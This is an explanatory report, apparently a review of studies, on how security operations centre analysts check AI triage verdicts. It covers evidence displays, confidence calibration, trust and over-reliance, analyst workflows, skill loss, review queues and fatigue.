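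All of these experiments observe people who are new to the AI. Their trust may change after months of correct verdicts, or after one embarrassing miss. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* treats trust as developing during an investigation and has participants work through simulated SOC scenarios with a triage tool, but a simulation is much shorter than a year of shifts.

A SOC that already plants known attacks in its audits can also use them to measure how much analysts defer to the agent's verdict, by showing the verdict for only a random half of the attacks. If the true catch rates were 83% and 54%, as in the trial, about 40 readings of planted attacks in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall from 83% to 73% would take about 265 in each half.

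## What reviewers need to see: evidence, explanations and confidence

Analysts review a case using what the SOC's software shows them, which limits the errors they can catch. Suppose an intruder logs in from abroad at 02:14 and adds a rule that forwards invoices to an outside mailbox. The AI judges the login harmless without searching the mail settings, so the rule doesn't appear on the analyst's screen.

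### One alert, three displays

The most basic display shows only the word "benign". An analyst can agree with it in a second, but checking it means repeating the triage, which takes about ten minutes by the earlier estimate.

A fuller display adds a confidence score and an explanation: "Benign, 96% confidence. The password was correct on the first attempt, and the employee often travels for work." Both statements are true, and the analyst can verify them. But the explanation doesn't mention the mail settings, so even an analyst who checked it carefully would miss the error.

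The third display is a record of the investigation with its gaps marked.

| Question | Where the AI looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was the password correct? | Sign-in log | Yes, on the first attempt |
| Has she logged in from this country before? | Sign-in log, past 90 days | No |
| Was her own laptop in use at 02:14? | Endpoint tool | Search failed |
| Is she travelling? | Nowhere | Not checked |
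| Did the mail settings change after the login? | Nowhere | Not checked |

The record shows that the verdict rests on a correct password, which a thief would also have. The analyst can go straight to the missing searches and find the forwarding rule. But an agent that overlooked the mail settings will not list them as a gap, so the SOC has to write down the searches each type of alert requires, and ordinary software has to compare that list with the log of what the agent ran.

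Suppose a reviewer takes 20 seconds to read the explanation, or five minutes to read the record and fill its gaps. At $70 an hour, using the record costs about $5.40 more per case. With a $10,000 loss per missed attack and two wrong verdicts in 952, as in the earlier example, the extra time is worth its cost if it raises the catch rate by at least 26 percentage points. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a rise of between five and six points is enough.

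Analysts seem to value output they can check. During the university deployment, Banstola and colleagues changed their agent so that each lookup saved a screenshot of the page the service returned. Analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the researchers concluded that ease of verification mattered most for adoption. However, the study had no comparison group, and reuse does not show that anyone examined the screenshots or that the reports were right.

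### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. If an AI calls 1,000 alerts benign with 95% confidence, and 950 are harmless and 50 are attacks, the score is calibrated at that level. If 150 are attacks, the AI is overconfident, because it was right only 85% of the time.

Language models will state a confidence when asked, but the number may not be based on past results. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a study of models that extract facts from threat reports, notes that stated confidence is often miscalibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the model is right. The study distinguishes calibration from consistency (giving the same answer each time) and ranking (giving higher scores to answers that are more likely to be right). A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and it can rank alerts well even if all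 its scores are too high.

Some confidence scores reflect the strength of the evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, AIDA's Judge is instructed to give a score of 0.8 or more only when the evidence directly supports the verdict, and 0.5 to 0.7 when the verdict is likely but the evidence is thin. This is useful to a reviewer, but it does not establish that 80% of the verdicts scored at 0.8 are right. A SOC would have to compare past scores with confirmed outcomes to find that out.

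### Why an average can hide rare attacks

If 1% of alerts are attacks, an AI that labels every alert benign with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses every attack.

A less extreme case is harder to notice. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 alerts the same 99% confidence of being benign, and 100 of them are attacks. The score is calibrated overall. However, 9,500 of the alerts are remote logins, with five attacks among them, and the other 500 are new forwarding rules, with 95 attacks. The confidence for a forwarding rule should therefore be 81%. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, makes a related point about formal error guarantees. A guarantee averaged over all alerts is limited by the averaging itself, not by a fault in one classifier's calibration.

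Scores can also lose their calibration between a test and a working SOC, because the base rate changes. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more often a piece of evidence appears with attacks than with harmless activity, and

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If 20% of test alerts are attacks, the odds of an attack before any evidence are 1 to 4. A calibrated score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 16. In a SOC where the base rate of attacks is 1%, the same evidence gives odds of 16 to 99, or a 14% chance of an attack. At a base rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 0.16%. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), which tests AI on snapshots of computer memory, points out that at a 1% base rate, a verdict is more likely right than wrong only if its likelihood ratio reaches 99.

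A SOC therefore needs to calibrate scores on its own alerts, and separately for the alert types that matter most. This is slow because confirmed attacks are scarce. *When Benign Is Unverified* concluded that its eight snapshots could not establish whether its scores were calibrated.

An analyst who sees a calibrated score still has to work out what to do. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes showing the calibrated probability with an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on costs. No analysts tried this display. The paper assumed that people who saw raw scores would escalate at 70%, and that people who saw the new display would follow its 9.1% threshold. The uncertainty label was meant to get doubtful alerts below that threshold escalated, but it had no effect in the simulation because "high uncertainty" covered only scores from 45% to 55%, which the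 rule already escalated.

### Confident wording

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) watched people use an AI triage tool in a simulated SOC. Each participant worked alone through the same sequence of clear, borderline and deliberately misleading alerts, while the software logged decisions and response times. The researchers also asked participants to explain their reasoning.

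Participants accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones. Long runs of high-confidence recommendations led participants to start accepting them almost automatically sooner, while more varied confidence slowed this shift. Participants who already distrusted the tool took cautious phrasing as confirmation of their doubts.

These effects are plausible, but the paper doesn't report the number of participants or any effect sizes, and not all participants were SOC analysts. It describes no groups that saw the same alert with different wording, so differences between the alerts could explain some of the behaviour. The paper also links early misleading advice to later distrust by comparing participants who received such advice with those who didn't, which is hard to reconcile with everyone having seen the same sequence. A SOC could test the wording effect with little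 effort by randomly varying the phrasing of identical verdicts.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports quantitative results from a study in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four displays.

| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload, 0–100 |
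|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence score, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Reviewers took less than a second longer with the combined display than with the score alone, and they made far more correct decisions. The combined display also did better than the "what would have changed" display, but the difference was not statistically significant. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons without questioning them.

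The experiment had no group without explanations, and Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, does not report how often the AI was wrong. If the AI was usually right, a display could raise accuracy just by getting people to agree with it more often. The study's "trust calibration" score measures how much people said they trusted the AI, not whether they trusted it in the right cases, so it does not resolve this problem.

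*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies outside security, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The explanation of the 02:14 verdict does not meet this condition, because checking it properly means redoing the triage. One-sided explanations are a particular risk. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also outside security and with 25 participants per condition, people who saw arguments both for and against an answer had the lowest share of wrong answers among the answers they accepted.

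People's stated trust in an AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked an AI's claims to their sources lowered people's stated trust but did not significantly change their reliance on the AI. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. If they act on that view, good explanations could lead them to accept a worse tool.

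### Google's incident summaries

A summary also hides evidence, because its readers may never open the case behind it. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique et al., 2025) studied summaries with 18 Google security analysts and 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023. The study ran from July to December 2024 and used Gemini 1.5 Flash. That model is now several generations old, so its scores are not an estimate of what current models can do.

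Fifteen analysts read the case records and compared the original human summary with one the AI had written alone. They preferred the human version in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the AI version in the other 83. They cited missing details in the AI summary in 73 comparisons (35%) and factual errors in 89 (42%). One AI summary implied that security tools had blocked some malware before it ran, although its first stage had run. The model was instructed to avoid technical words and write only two or three sentences, which may explain some of the omissions. Human summaries also had gaps, and analysts said the AI version was more complete in 87 comparisons.

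Summaries drafted by AI and edited by analysts did better. Analysts edited 75 AI drafts, at least 59% of which needed a factual correction. Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the originals in 17, and rated the rest about equal.

Some of that advantage may have come from extra care, because the participants were writing for a study, whereas the original authors wrote their summaries during daily work, perhaps under time pressure. Participants also wrote summaries from scratch, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the two judges did not assess them. The AI did not clearly save time either. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant found it "mentally taxing" to work out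 whether the AI had made factual errors. Another valued writing summaries as a final check that the investigation had followed up every lead, and a ready-made draft could remove that check.

### An explanation tool that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) tested an explanation tool in the live work of 11 analysts at a large company. A classifier judged whether files were malicious, and the tool charted the ten features that had most influenced each judgement. The tool used SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction.

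The classifier produced 2,834 alerts over 79 days, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the older explanation in two of the nine cases promoted before the new tool was introduced, and the new explanation in two of the eight promoted afterwards. The data cannot show whether the new tool improved accuracy, though the researchers report that it did not. They recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether the analysts were right, and analysts opened an explanation in only four cases.

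The evidence that analysts ignored the tool is stronger. They did so partly because it sat in a menu in a separate program and some of them had missed the training. They could also examine the suspicious file itself and had other sources that were easier to read. Above all, they needed to decide whether a file was dangerous, and there were quicker ways to do that than understanding why one of several detectors had flagged it. The tool also lacked a confidence score, which all three specialists who maintained the classifier wanted.

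*ContextBuddy* also uses SHAP, but its main function is to select which evidence to show. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) trained it on simulated analysts' choices, then tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. The display gave evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. Participants classified 86.5% of alerts correctly and took 142 seconds per alert when they saw only the features ContextBuddy had selected, compared with 65.4% and 187 seconds when they saw every feature.

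Each participant judged only four alerts per condition, so the improvement amounts to 45 correct answers instead of 34. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, which the AI tended to misclassify as an attack. When participants could switch between the selected features and the full set, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. That condition always came last and used different alerts, so fatigue or harder alerts could explain the fall.

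Participants had explanations with both the full and the selected features, so the gain probably came from removing distractions. Novices facing dozens of unfamiliar measurements benefit more from this than analysts who already know where to look. Selection can also omit evidence the reviewer needs, a risk this small test could not measure. If ContextBuddy left the mail settings out of the 02:14 case, a reviewer restricted to its selection could not find the forwarding rule. A SOC that filters evidence should at least list what it has left out.

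### Delaying or hiding the verdict

A display can also encourage independent judgement by controlling when the verdict appears. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment outside security, tested three ways to do this: showing the AI's suggestion only on request, after people had made a first decision that they could then revise, or after a 30-second wait. According to *AI Watchdog*, such designs reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. However, three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

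The security experiments described here do not settle whether these designs would help analysts catch more of an AI's errors. Microsoft's trial comes closest, since analysts who saw wrong benign verdicts missed far more attacks than a control group that saw no verdicts. But the control group also received its emails in a different order. A blind group had the AI's order without its verdicts, but Bono does not report how many planted misses that group caught. Singh and colleagues withheld a recommendation throughout, so they could not compare withholding it with showing it. The randomised test with planted attacks suggested earlier could help answer this if some analysts made a first decision before seeing the verdict.

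The designs also differ greatly in how much analyst time they take. A 30-second wait on each of the 952 benign verdicts in the earlier example would add about eight hours, some of which analysts could spend reading the evidence. A full independent triage of each case, at ten minutes, would take 159 hours. If independent judgement proves helpful, SOC analysts could make time for it mainly in audit samples and in cases where a required search failed or never ran.

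## How analysts and AI divide the work in operating centres

In the working SOCs that researchers have studied, analysts mostly judge alerts themselves and use AI to explain commands, draft reports and write search queries. When an AI agent investigates the whole alert, the first person to check its work can be a junior analyst, who knows least about what a complete investigation should contain.

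### Ten months of questions at eSentire

eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, gave its analysts access to GPT-4 through an internal web page. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed the 3,090 usable queries that 45 analysts sent between May 2023 and March 2024, sorting them by wording, subject and purpose.

About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically what a particular command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about scripts and other code. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Lochner and Keplinger (2025) used topic-modelling software on what appear to be the same logs and found that about 40% of use was for understanding complex strings of text. The two analyses agree on the main use, but they are not independent evidence for it.

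Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% did, and these came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves.

The way eSentire set up the tool may also explain why analysts rarely asked GPT-4 for verdicts. It had no access to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. A model given only one command from a case has little basis for a verdict, so analysts had little reason to ask for one. They might ask much more often if they had an agent that could search the logs.

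The model may also have had more influence than the 4% suggests. When it explained commands, it often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still get an opinion on whether it was dangerous. The researchers did not categorise the answers systematically, so nobody knows how often this happened or whether it changed a decision.

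Analysts' use of the AI grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 a day in early 2024. The number of active analysts rose more slowly, from 18 in July to 25 in February, so the average number of queries per analyst also increased. Use was uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 queries while 34 of the 45 were light users. Thirteen analysts stopped within two months, including one who had just received two wrong answers in a row, although others continued after seeing apparent errors.

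The logs record participants' use of GPT-4 but not whether it improved their decisions. They do not measure triage speed, missed attacks or the accuracy of GPT-4's answers, and people may keep using a convenient tool even if it is sometimes wrong. The researchers also did not separate the queries by role. Apart from three interns, every participant had three to five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

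### Six months inside a live SOC

Analysts can easily ignore a chatbot on a separate page. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when researchers built tools around analysts' own tasks. Two doctoral researchers worked remotely alongside the staff of a multinational company's SOC for six months. The study had 18 participants, including the head of security and members of neighbouring teams.

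*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, an earlier workshop paper on the project by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, reports that people in the company wanted different things from AI. The legal team wanted faster root cause analysis, the urgent work of establishing how a serious incident happened. The SOC director was more interested in finding computers that the security software could not detect. The analysts asked how the researchers' demonstration tool worked and how it would fit into their day.

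The researchers built three tools, and analysts' reactions to them depended heavily on the data each tool could use:

- The query builder writes searches for the SIEM. Analysts disliked the first version, which had learned almost entirely from the vendor's published examples and filled in generic or invented values because it could not read the alert. They used it more after the researchers added a box for pasting in logs and the SOC director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work.
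- The asset discovery tool looks for computers that have stopped reporting to the security platform and drafts emails to their owners. It needed automatic access to internal systems, which the company's AI governance team had not approved by the end of the study. Analysts had to supply the data by hand, which removed much of the benefit.
- The root cause tool turns incident records into a draft account of what happened, with evidence, possible causes and gaps in the data. The researchers instructed it to state when information was unavailable instead of guessing. Analysts tried successive versions on real incidents, and by the second demonstration they found its suggestions more relevant and saw that it could save time.

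According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts came to rely on a tool's output if they could quickly compare it with what they already knew, if similar inputs gave similar results, and if it saved more work than it took to check. Even then, they often used it only as a starting point.

These are sensible tests of whether a tool is usable but weaker tests of whether it is right. A model can make the same mistake every time, and analysts can check an answer against their own knowledge only if they know enough. One analyst said of the tools, "It helps with things I don't know", but errors about those things would be the hardest for that analyst to spot. Trust also came partly from people. A respected insider introduced the researchers, and early on, mentioning this person's name was enough to get approvals.

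The study is good evidence that involving analysts can turn a rejected tool into one they use. It did not measure whether investigations became more accurate, and the people who judged the tools' success had built them. The director also told analysts to supply examples, so adoption was not entirely their choice, and the work added to their already busy schedules.

### What practitioners hand over and what they keep

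*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* covers a much wider range of workplaces, drawing on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Each participant listed possible uses of language models, placed them on a grid of impact against feasibility, and sketched an ideal workflow.

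The researchers grouped the answers into 15 uses. Participants rated incident reporting as both valuable and feasible. Writing reports is tedious, mistakes are usually visible in the text, and the analyst who investigated the case can correct them. One engineer's SOC was testing AI-written reports at the time of the interview and later put them into production. Almost all participants also found language models helpful for summarising news about threats.

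Most opposed letting AI make the core decisions in detecting and analysing incidents, though many welcomed its help. A common objection was that the model lacked information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. There were exceptions, such as the security chief of a company with over 150,000 employees, who had already automated the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

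These opinions on feasibility may soon be out of date, because they came mostly from experience with general-purpose models during a period when the models improved a great deal. AIDA, the agent described earlier, missed only about 3% of attack alerts in its main test, although that test was unusually favourable. The objection about missing context is likely to last longer, because a better model will still lack information that nobody has given it, such as a backup schedule.

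As practitioners handed over more work, their main worry moved from false alarms to misses. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief said. In almost all the interviews, practitioners gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, and a majority wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. Erring this way gives analysts more alerts to check. The Amazon agent discussed earlier did so, and at a 1% base rate it would send them 273 of every 1,000 alerts.

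Practitioners' online discussions show a similar division of work. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts written between December 2022 and September 2025. Triage and incident response was the most discussed use, appearing in 43% of the posts that mentioned a use. But among posts about tools that people had adopted, 28% described writing scripts and queries, 26% reporting, and only 18% triage and response. Only five posts described AI handling whole classes of routine tasks with almost no human involvement.

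The Reddit posts conflict with the interviews on errors. Reddit users often praised language models for clearing away false alarms, and Nath and colleagues were surprised to find less concern about missed attacks than in studies of older AI tools. The difference may be partly due to method, because the interviewers defined over-reliance for participants and asked them to rate its risk, whereas nobody prompted the Reddit users to consider it. A SOC also sees the false alarms that a tool removes but may never learn about the attacks it missed, so unprompted praise is poor evidence that misses are rare.

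Fifty-five Reddit posts described AI's reliability negatively and three described it positively. One user reported spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI's behaviour as dealing with incidents. Another said that AI had cut triage from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The researchers could not verify the users' jobs or figures, and people who post about AI may be unusually keen on it or annoyed by it.

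### Where the checking falls

When an agent takes over tier 1 analysts' searches, those analysts are the obvious choice to review its output because the alert already belongs to them. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes this arrangement at a university SOC where the tier 1 analysts are students. The analyst accepts the agent's draft report or sends the agent back with more instructions. Tier 2 sees only escalated cases, so a student who accepts a wrong benign verdict may be the last person to investigate the alert.

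Only the researchers who built the agent had tested it. They triaged eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with its help, and alternated the order. On tickets they had not seen before, triage took an average of 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent. The six-minute saving is a rough estimate, because each average covers only four tickets and the researchers were testing their own agent. It also assumes that nobody else needs to check the result.

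Some SOCs do give that second check to senior staff. One engineer interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said experienced colleagues review the model's output and cross-check it manually. Some participants believed only experts can reliably spot its errors, while others thought it most useful to juniors. If both are right, the AI saves juniors time but adds work for seniors. If a senior analyst spent six minutes checking each of those university tickets, the SOC would save no time overall and would have moved the work to its scarcest staff. Seniors are also not always the better reviewers, since the newest analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial found more of the attacks.

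Engineers check other output, including AI-written scripts and detection rules. One engineer insisted on understanding a script before running it in a customer's environment. A wrong verdict usually affects one case, but a bad rule can affect thousands of later alerts. An hour spent checking a rule may therefore prevent more loss than an hour on individual alerts. One analyst's SOC already requires at least two people to approve a new response playbook before anyone uses it.

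Managers and governance teams decide what the AI may access and who must review its output, but they may not notice when the review stops. A SOC manager described how people could skip a check because the tool works well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody formally assigned to it. In the interviews, managers tended to stress the value of automation, while analysts tended to stress the need for manual verification. A manager can check whether reviews still happen by tracking how often analysts open the evidence and overturn verdicts, and by planting known errors to see whether analysts catch them.

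### Does automating triage stop people becoming experts?

Bainbridge worried that automation removes the practice that builds expertise, and AI triage has revived that worry. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that the industry could destroy the training ground for its future experts. Nath and colleagues call the problem circular, because supervising AI requires the experience that the automated tasks used to provide.

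Losing that practice could erode experienced analysts' skills and keep new analysts from acquiring them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines de-skilling as the decay of an existing skill through long disuse. A SOC could detect that by comparing an analyst's unaided work with earlier results. This comparison isn't possible for a new analyst who has always worked with AI and may never have acquired the skill, because there are no earlier unaided results.

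None of the SOC studies described here measured either effect. The interviews contain predictions, such as one analyst's comparison with people who can no longer read a paper map. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, forecasts that 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030, according to The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* This forecast shows that informed people are worried, but it does not measure skill loss. The ethics paper cites medical studies in which reliance on AI diagnosis reduced practitioners' ability to work independently. Those studies make skill loss in a SOC plausible but do not show how large or how rapid it would be.

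In a 2026 workforce survey by the SANS Institute, 16% of organisations reported that AI had reduced their headcount. SOC and security analysts were the most affected group, named by 32% of the organisations whose roles had changed. SC Media (2026) reports that 39% of organisations in the survey had seen no AI-related reduction in roles, using a broader measure that counts hiring freezes as reductions. Fewer junior posts would mean fewer people learning the work, even if those who remained learned it just as well.

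Conventional automation, not just language models, has taken over some analyst work. One Reddit user said their company dismissed all eight of its tier 1 staff because conventional playbooks already handled nearly everything. An AI tool took over phishing review, the only task they still did by hand.

The main reply to the warning is that juniors can learn from cases that AI has prepared. A new recruit in the SOC that Hahn and colleagues studied began investigations with the root cause tool to decide how to approach them, and thought it could help train others. Another Reddit user suggested that verifying AI output could become a tier 1 job. Some SOCs also use AI for training. The security chief who automated impossible-traveller alerts reported faster onboarding with an assistant that writes training material for each skill level. An engineer was pleased that juniors now take their questions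 to a searchable AI knowledge base, which left seniors free for other work. However, seniors may also hear less about what juniors misunderstand.

AI-prepared cases could even give juniors more practice with attacks. In the earlier example, the AI flagged 48 of 1,000 alerts, and eight of those were real attacks. At ten minutes each, a junior could read all 48 in an eight-hour shift. A junior who read 48 unsorted alerts instead would have a little under a 40% chance of seeing at least one attack. However, a junior who read only flagged alerts would see far less ordinary activity and none of the attacks the AI missed, which are the ones a future reviewer most needs to recognise.

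A prepared case also gives little practice in deciding what to look for. If the agent has already chosen the searches, the junior learns to judge the evidence on the page but may not learn to ask about the mail settings. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026), in *Toss If Perishable*, tested training aimed at this skill. They gave 25 students mock investigations of a data breach and a ransomware attack, with no SOC tools or playbook. The students had to request each piece of data and, in the first scenario, explain to a researcher why they wanted it before receiving it.

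The students enjoyed the exercises and expected them to help their careers. The researchers observed 20 hours of training, and the study shows that such training is practical. They did not compare the students with an untrained group, so the study does not show whether the training produces better analysts.

A SOC could combine training with the random audits described earlier by having junior analysts investigate some closed alerts before they see the AI's report. Five a day would take about 50 minutes and cost about $58 at the earlier labour rate. A senior analyst would have to review some of the answers, because a beginner's failure to find a problem provides little assurance and beginners learn little without feedback. Planted attacks would provide known answers and let the SOC record how often each junior catches an attack without AI. To get data that the current debate lacks, the SOC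 could randomly assign some new analysts to this routine and others to AI-prepared cases alone, then test both groups without AI after six months.

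## Review workload, queues and fatigue

Checks on AI verdicts, random audits and training cases take up the same analysts' time. Cases begin to wait well before those analysts are fully occupied, because work arrives unevenly. If ten alerts arrive at once and none in the next ten minutes, a team that reviews one a minute can finish them all in that time, but the last one still waits nine minutes. Quiet periods don't prevent these delays, because the team can't review alerts before they arrive.

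### How waiting time grows

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of cases that arrive per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number the team can clear per hour when it always has a case to work on. Utilisation is λ/μ, the share of time the team is busy. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The table represents a team that clears 60 cases an hour as a single server, like one analyst who averages a minute per case.

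| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |
| 66 | 110% | Keeps growing |

At 54 arrivals an hour, the team is idle for an average of six minutes an hour, yet the average case spends nine minutes waiting and one under review. At 59 arrivals an hour, that ten-minute total rises to an hour. At 66, the formula no longer applies because six more cases arrive each hour than the team can review, so the backlog grows by 48 in an eight-hour shift. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of payment fraud, sizes its standard review team for 80% utilisation, which leaves some room for busy periods.

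The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely, and that analysts take cases in order and never abandon one. It also treats the team as one server, which slightly understates the time. Six analysts who each average six minutes per case would take about 13 minutes at 54 arrivals an hour and 63 minutes at 59. The one-hour figure is a long-run average, reached only after roughly ten days of continuous operation, so delays would be shorter for a team that starts each morning with an empty queue. They would be longer in a SOC whose alerts arrive in bursts.

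### When AI saves work but lengthens the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for different patterns of review time:

average wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is utilisation, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. The simple formula corresponds to c² = 1. If every review took the same time, c² would be 0 and the wait would halve.

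AI tends to raise c² because most of its drafts need only a quick check, but a missed error can require a long repair later. Suppose 54 cases an hour reach the team in the example. With AI, each takes half a minute to check, but one in 20 later needs another nine minutes of the team's time. Average work per case falls from 60 seconds to 57, but the average wait rises from nine minutes to about 15.

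The same model shows when AI can stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing. If 66 cases arrive each hour and the AI route takes 0.7 minutes of team time per case, including repairs, more than 30% of cases must take that route. If it takes more than a minute per case, no share is enough. These results are mathematical, and Bartolucci and Vivo's model treats all reviewers as one pool, although the scarce reviewers in a SOC may be a few senior staff.

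Counting cases can also exaggerate how much work AI has saved. Suppose that 36 of the 54 hourly cases are easy and take half a minute each, while the other 18 take two minutes each. If AI closes all the easy ones, the number of cases falls by two-thirds but the work falls by only one-third. The team can now clear 30 cases an hour, down from 60, and the simple formula gives an average of five minutes from arrival to completion. A manager who kept using the old service rate would expect 1.4 minutes.

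If that manager halved the team, it would clear 15 hard cases an hour while 18 arrived, and the backlog would grow by 24 per shift. If checking the AI's report stretched each hard case to three minutes, even the full team could clear only 20 an hour, and the average time would be 30 minutes, three times what it was before the AI was introduced.

### Staffing with almost no slack

*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) modelled the first inspection of alerts at a SOC run by the US Army Research Laboratory. About 1,919 alerts arrived each hour, and the analysts could inspect 1,920. If those rates had stayed constant, the average wait would have been about half an hour, given that every inspection took the same time. In practice, absences and faulty sensors reduced capacity. The figures imply a team of eight, so losing one analyst would add 239 alerts to the backlog every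 hour. After about 18 hours, the backlog would reach 4,350 alerts, which the researchers equate with a four-hour average wait, the longest the laboratory would accept.

As a remedy, the laboratory proposed a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections every two weeks, or 120 analyst-hours, with software deciding when to use it. Shah and colleagues simulated an attacker who sent extra alerts to overwhelm the team. The software kept up as long as these alerts did not outnumber the reserve. But it failed against an attacker who noticed that the software called up inspections in blocks of 60 and sent alerts in other amounts, which used up the reserve with little effort. Retraining the software against this tactic fixed the problem in the simulation.

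This research measured backlog, not whether analysts recognised attacks. The laboratory's first inspection took about 15 seconds, compared with the ten minutes per ticketed alert used earlier. Large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, according to Fuchs (2026) in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*. Handling 3,000 alerts would take 12.5 hours at 15 seconds each, but 500 hours at ten minutes each, or about 63 eight-hour shifts without breaks.

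### Fast checks or careful ones

A team with a fixed number of hours can check many cases briefly or a few thoroughly. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer additional errors than the one before, and that some errors survive any amount of review. The next table applies a curve of that shape to invented figures. In this example, opening a case takes three minutes before the analyst reads anything, reviewers can catch at most 80% of errors, and 1% of the verdicts they check are wrong.

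| Reading time per case | Cases per eight-hour shift | Catch rate | Errors caught per 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 87 | 31% | 27 |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 51% | 30 |
| 10 minutes | 37 | 69% | 26 |

The middle option catches the most errors, but only by a small margin. If opening a case took no time, the shortest reviews would catch the most by a wide margin. Software that gathers evidence in advance therefore makes short reviews more attractive, provided analysts can still spot errors in two and a half minutes. A SOC would need to measure how its own analysts' detection rate changes with review time, by planting known errors and recording how long analysts spend on each.

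Attackers can exploit the same limit. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes a flood of fake attacks that keeps operators too busy to deal with the real one. For example, an attacker might trigger hundreds of failed database logins while slowly changing the temperature of a reactor. Its software makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that operators can finish the inspection they are on. In simulations, this cut the risk by up to 20%. The operators were simulated too, based on assumptions from psychology about stress and attention, so the 20% is not a forecast for real analysts.

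### Fatigue and rare attacks

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three measurable signs: too many uninvestigated alerts, too many false alarms, and accuracy that falls as a shift goes on. Analysts under this pressure may suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, or rely on the tool's severity score. A SOC can count uninvestigated alerts from its records, but it needs cases with known answers to detect falling accuracy. As evidence that accuracy falls, Ndichu and colleagues mainly cite Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews with analysts. The analysts may well be right, but their accounts don't show how large the decline is or when in a shift it begins.

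Even a rested reviewer may be more likely to miss attacks when they are rare. In laboratory searches of images, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they become quicker to decide that nothing is there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the earlier example, about one in six of the alerts that the AI flagged would be a real attack, compared with one in 476 of those it cleared. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst reading the cleared alerts would spend about two working weeks on harmless cases for each real attack.

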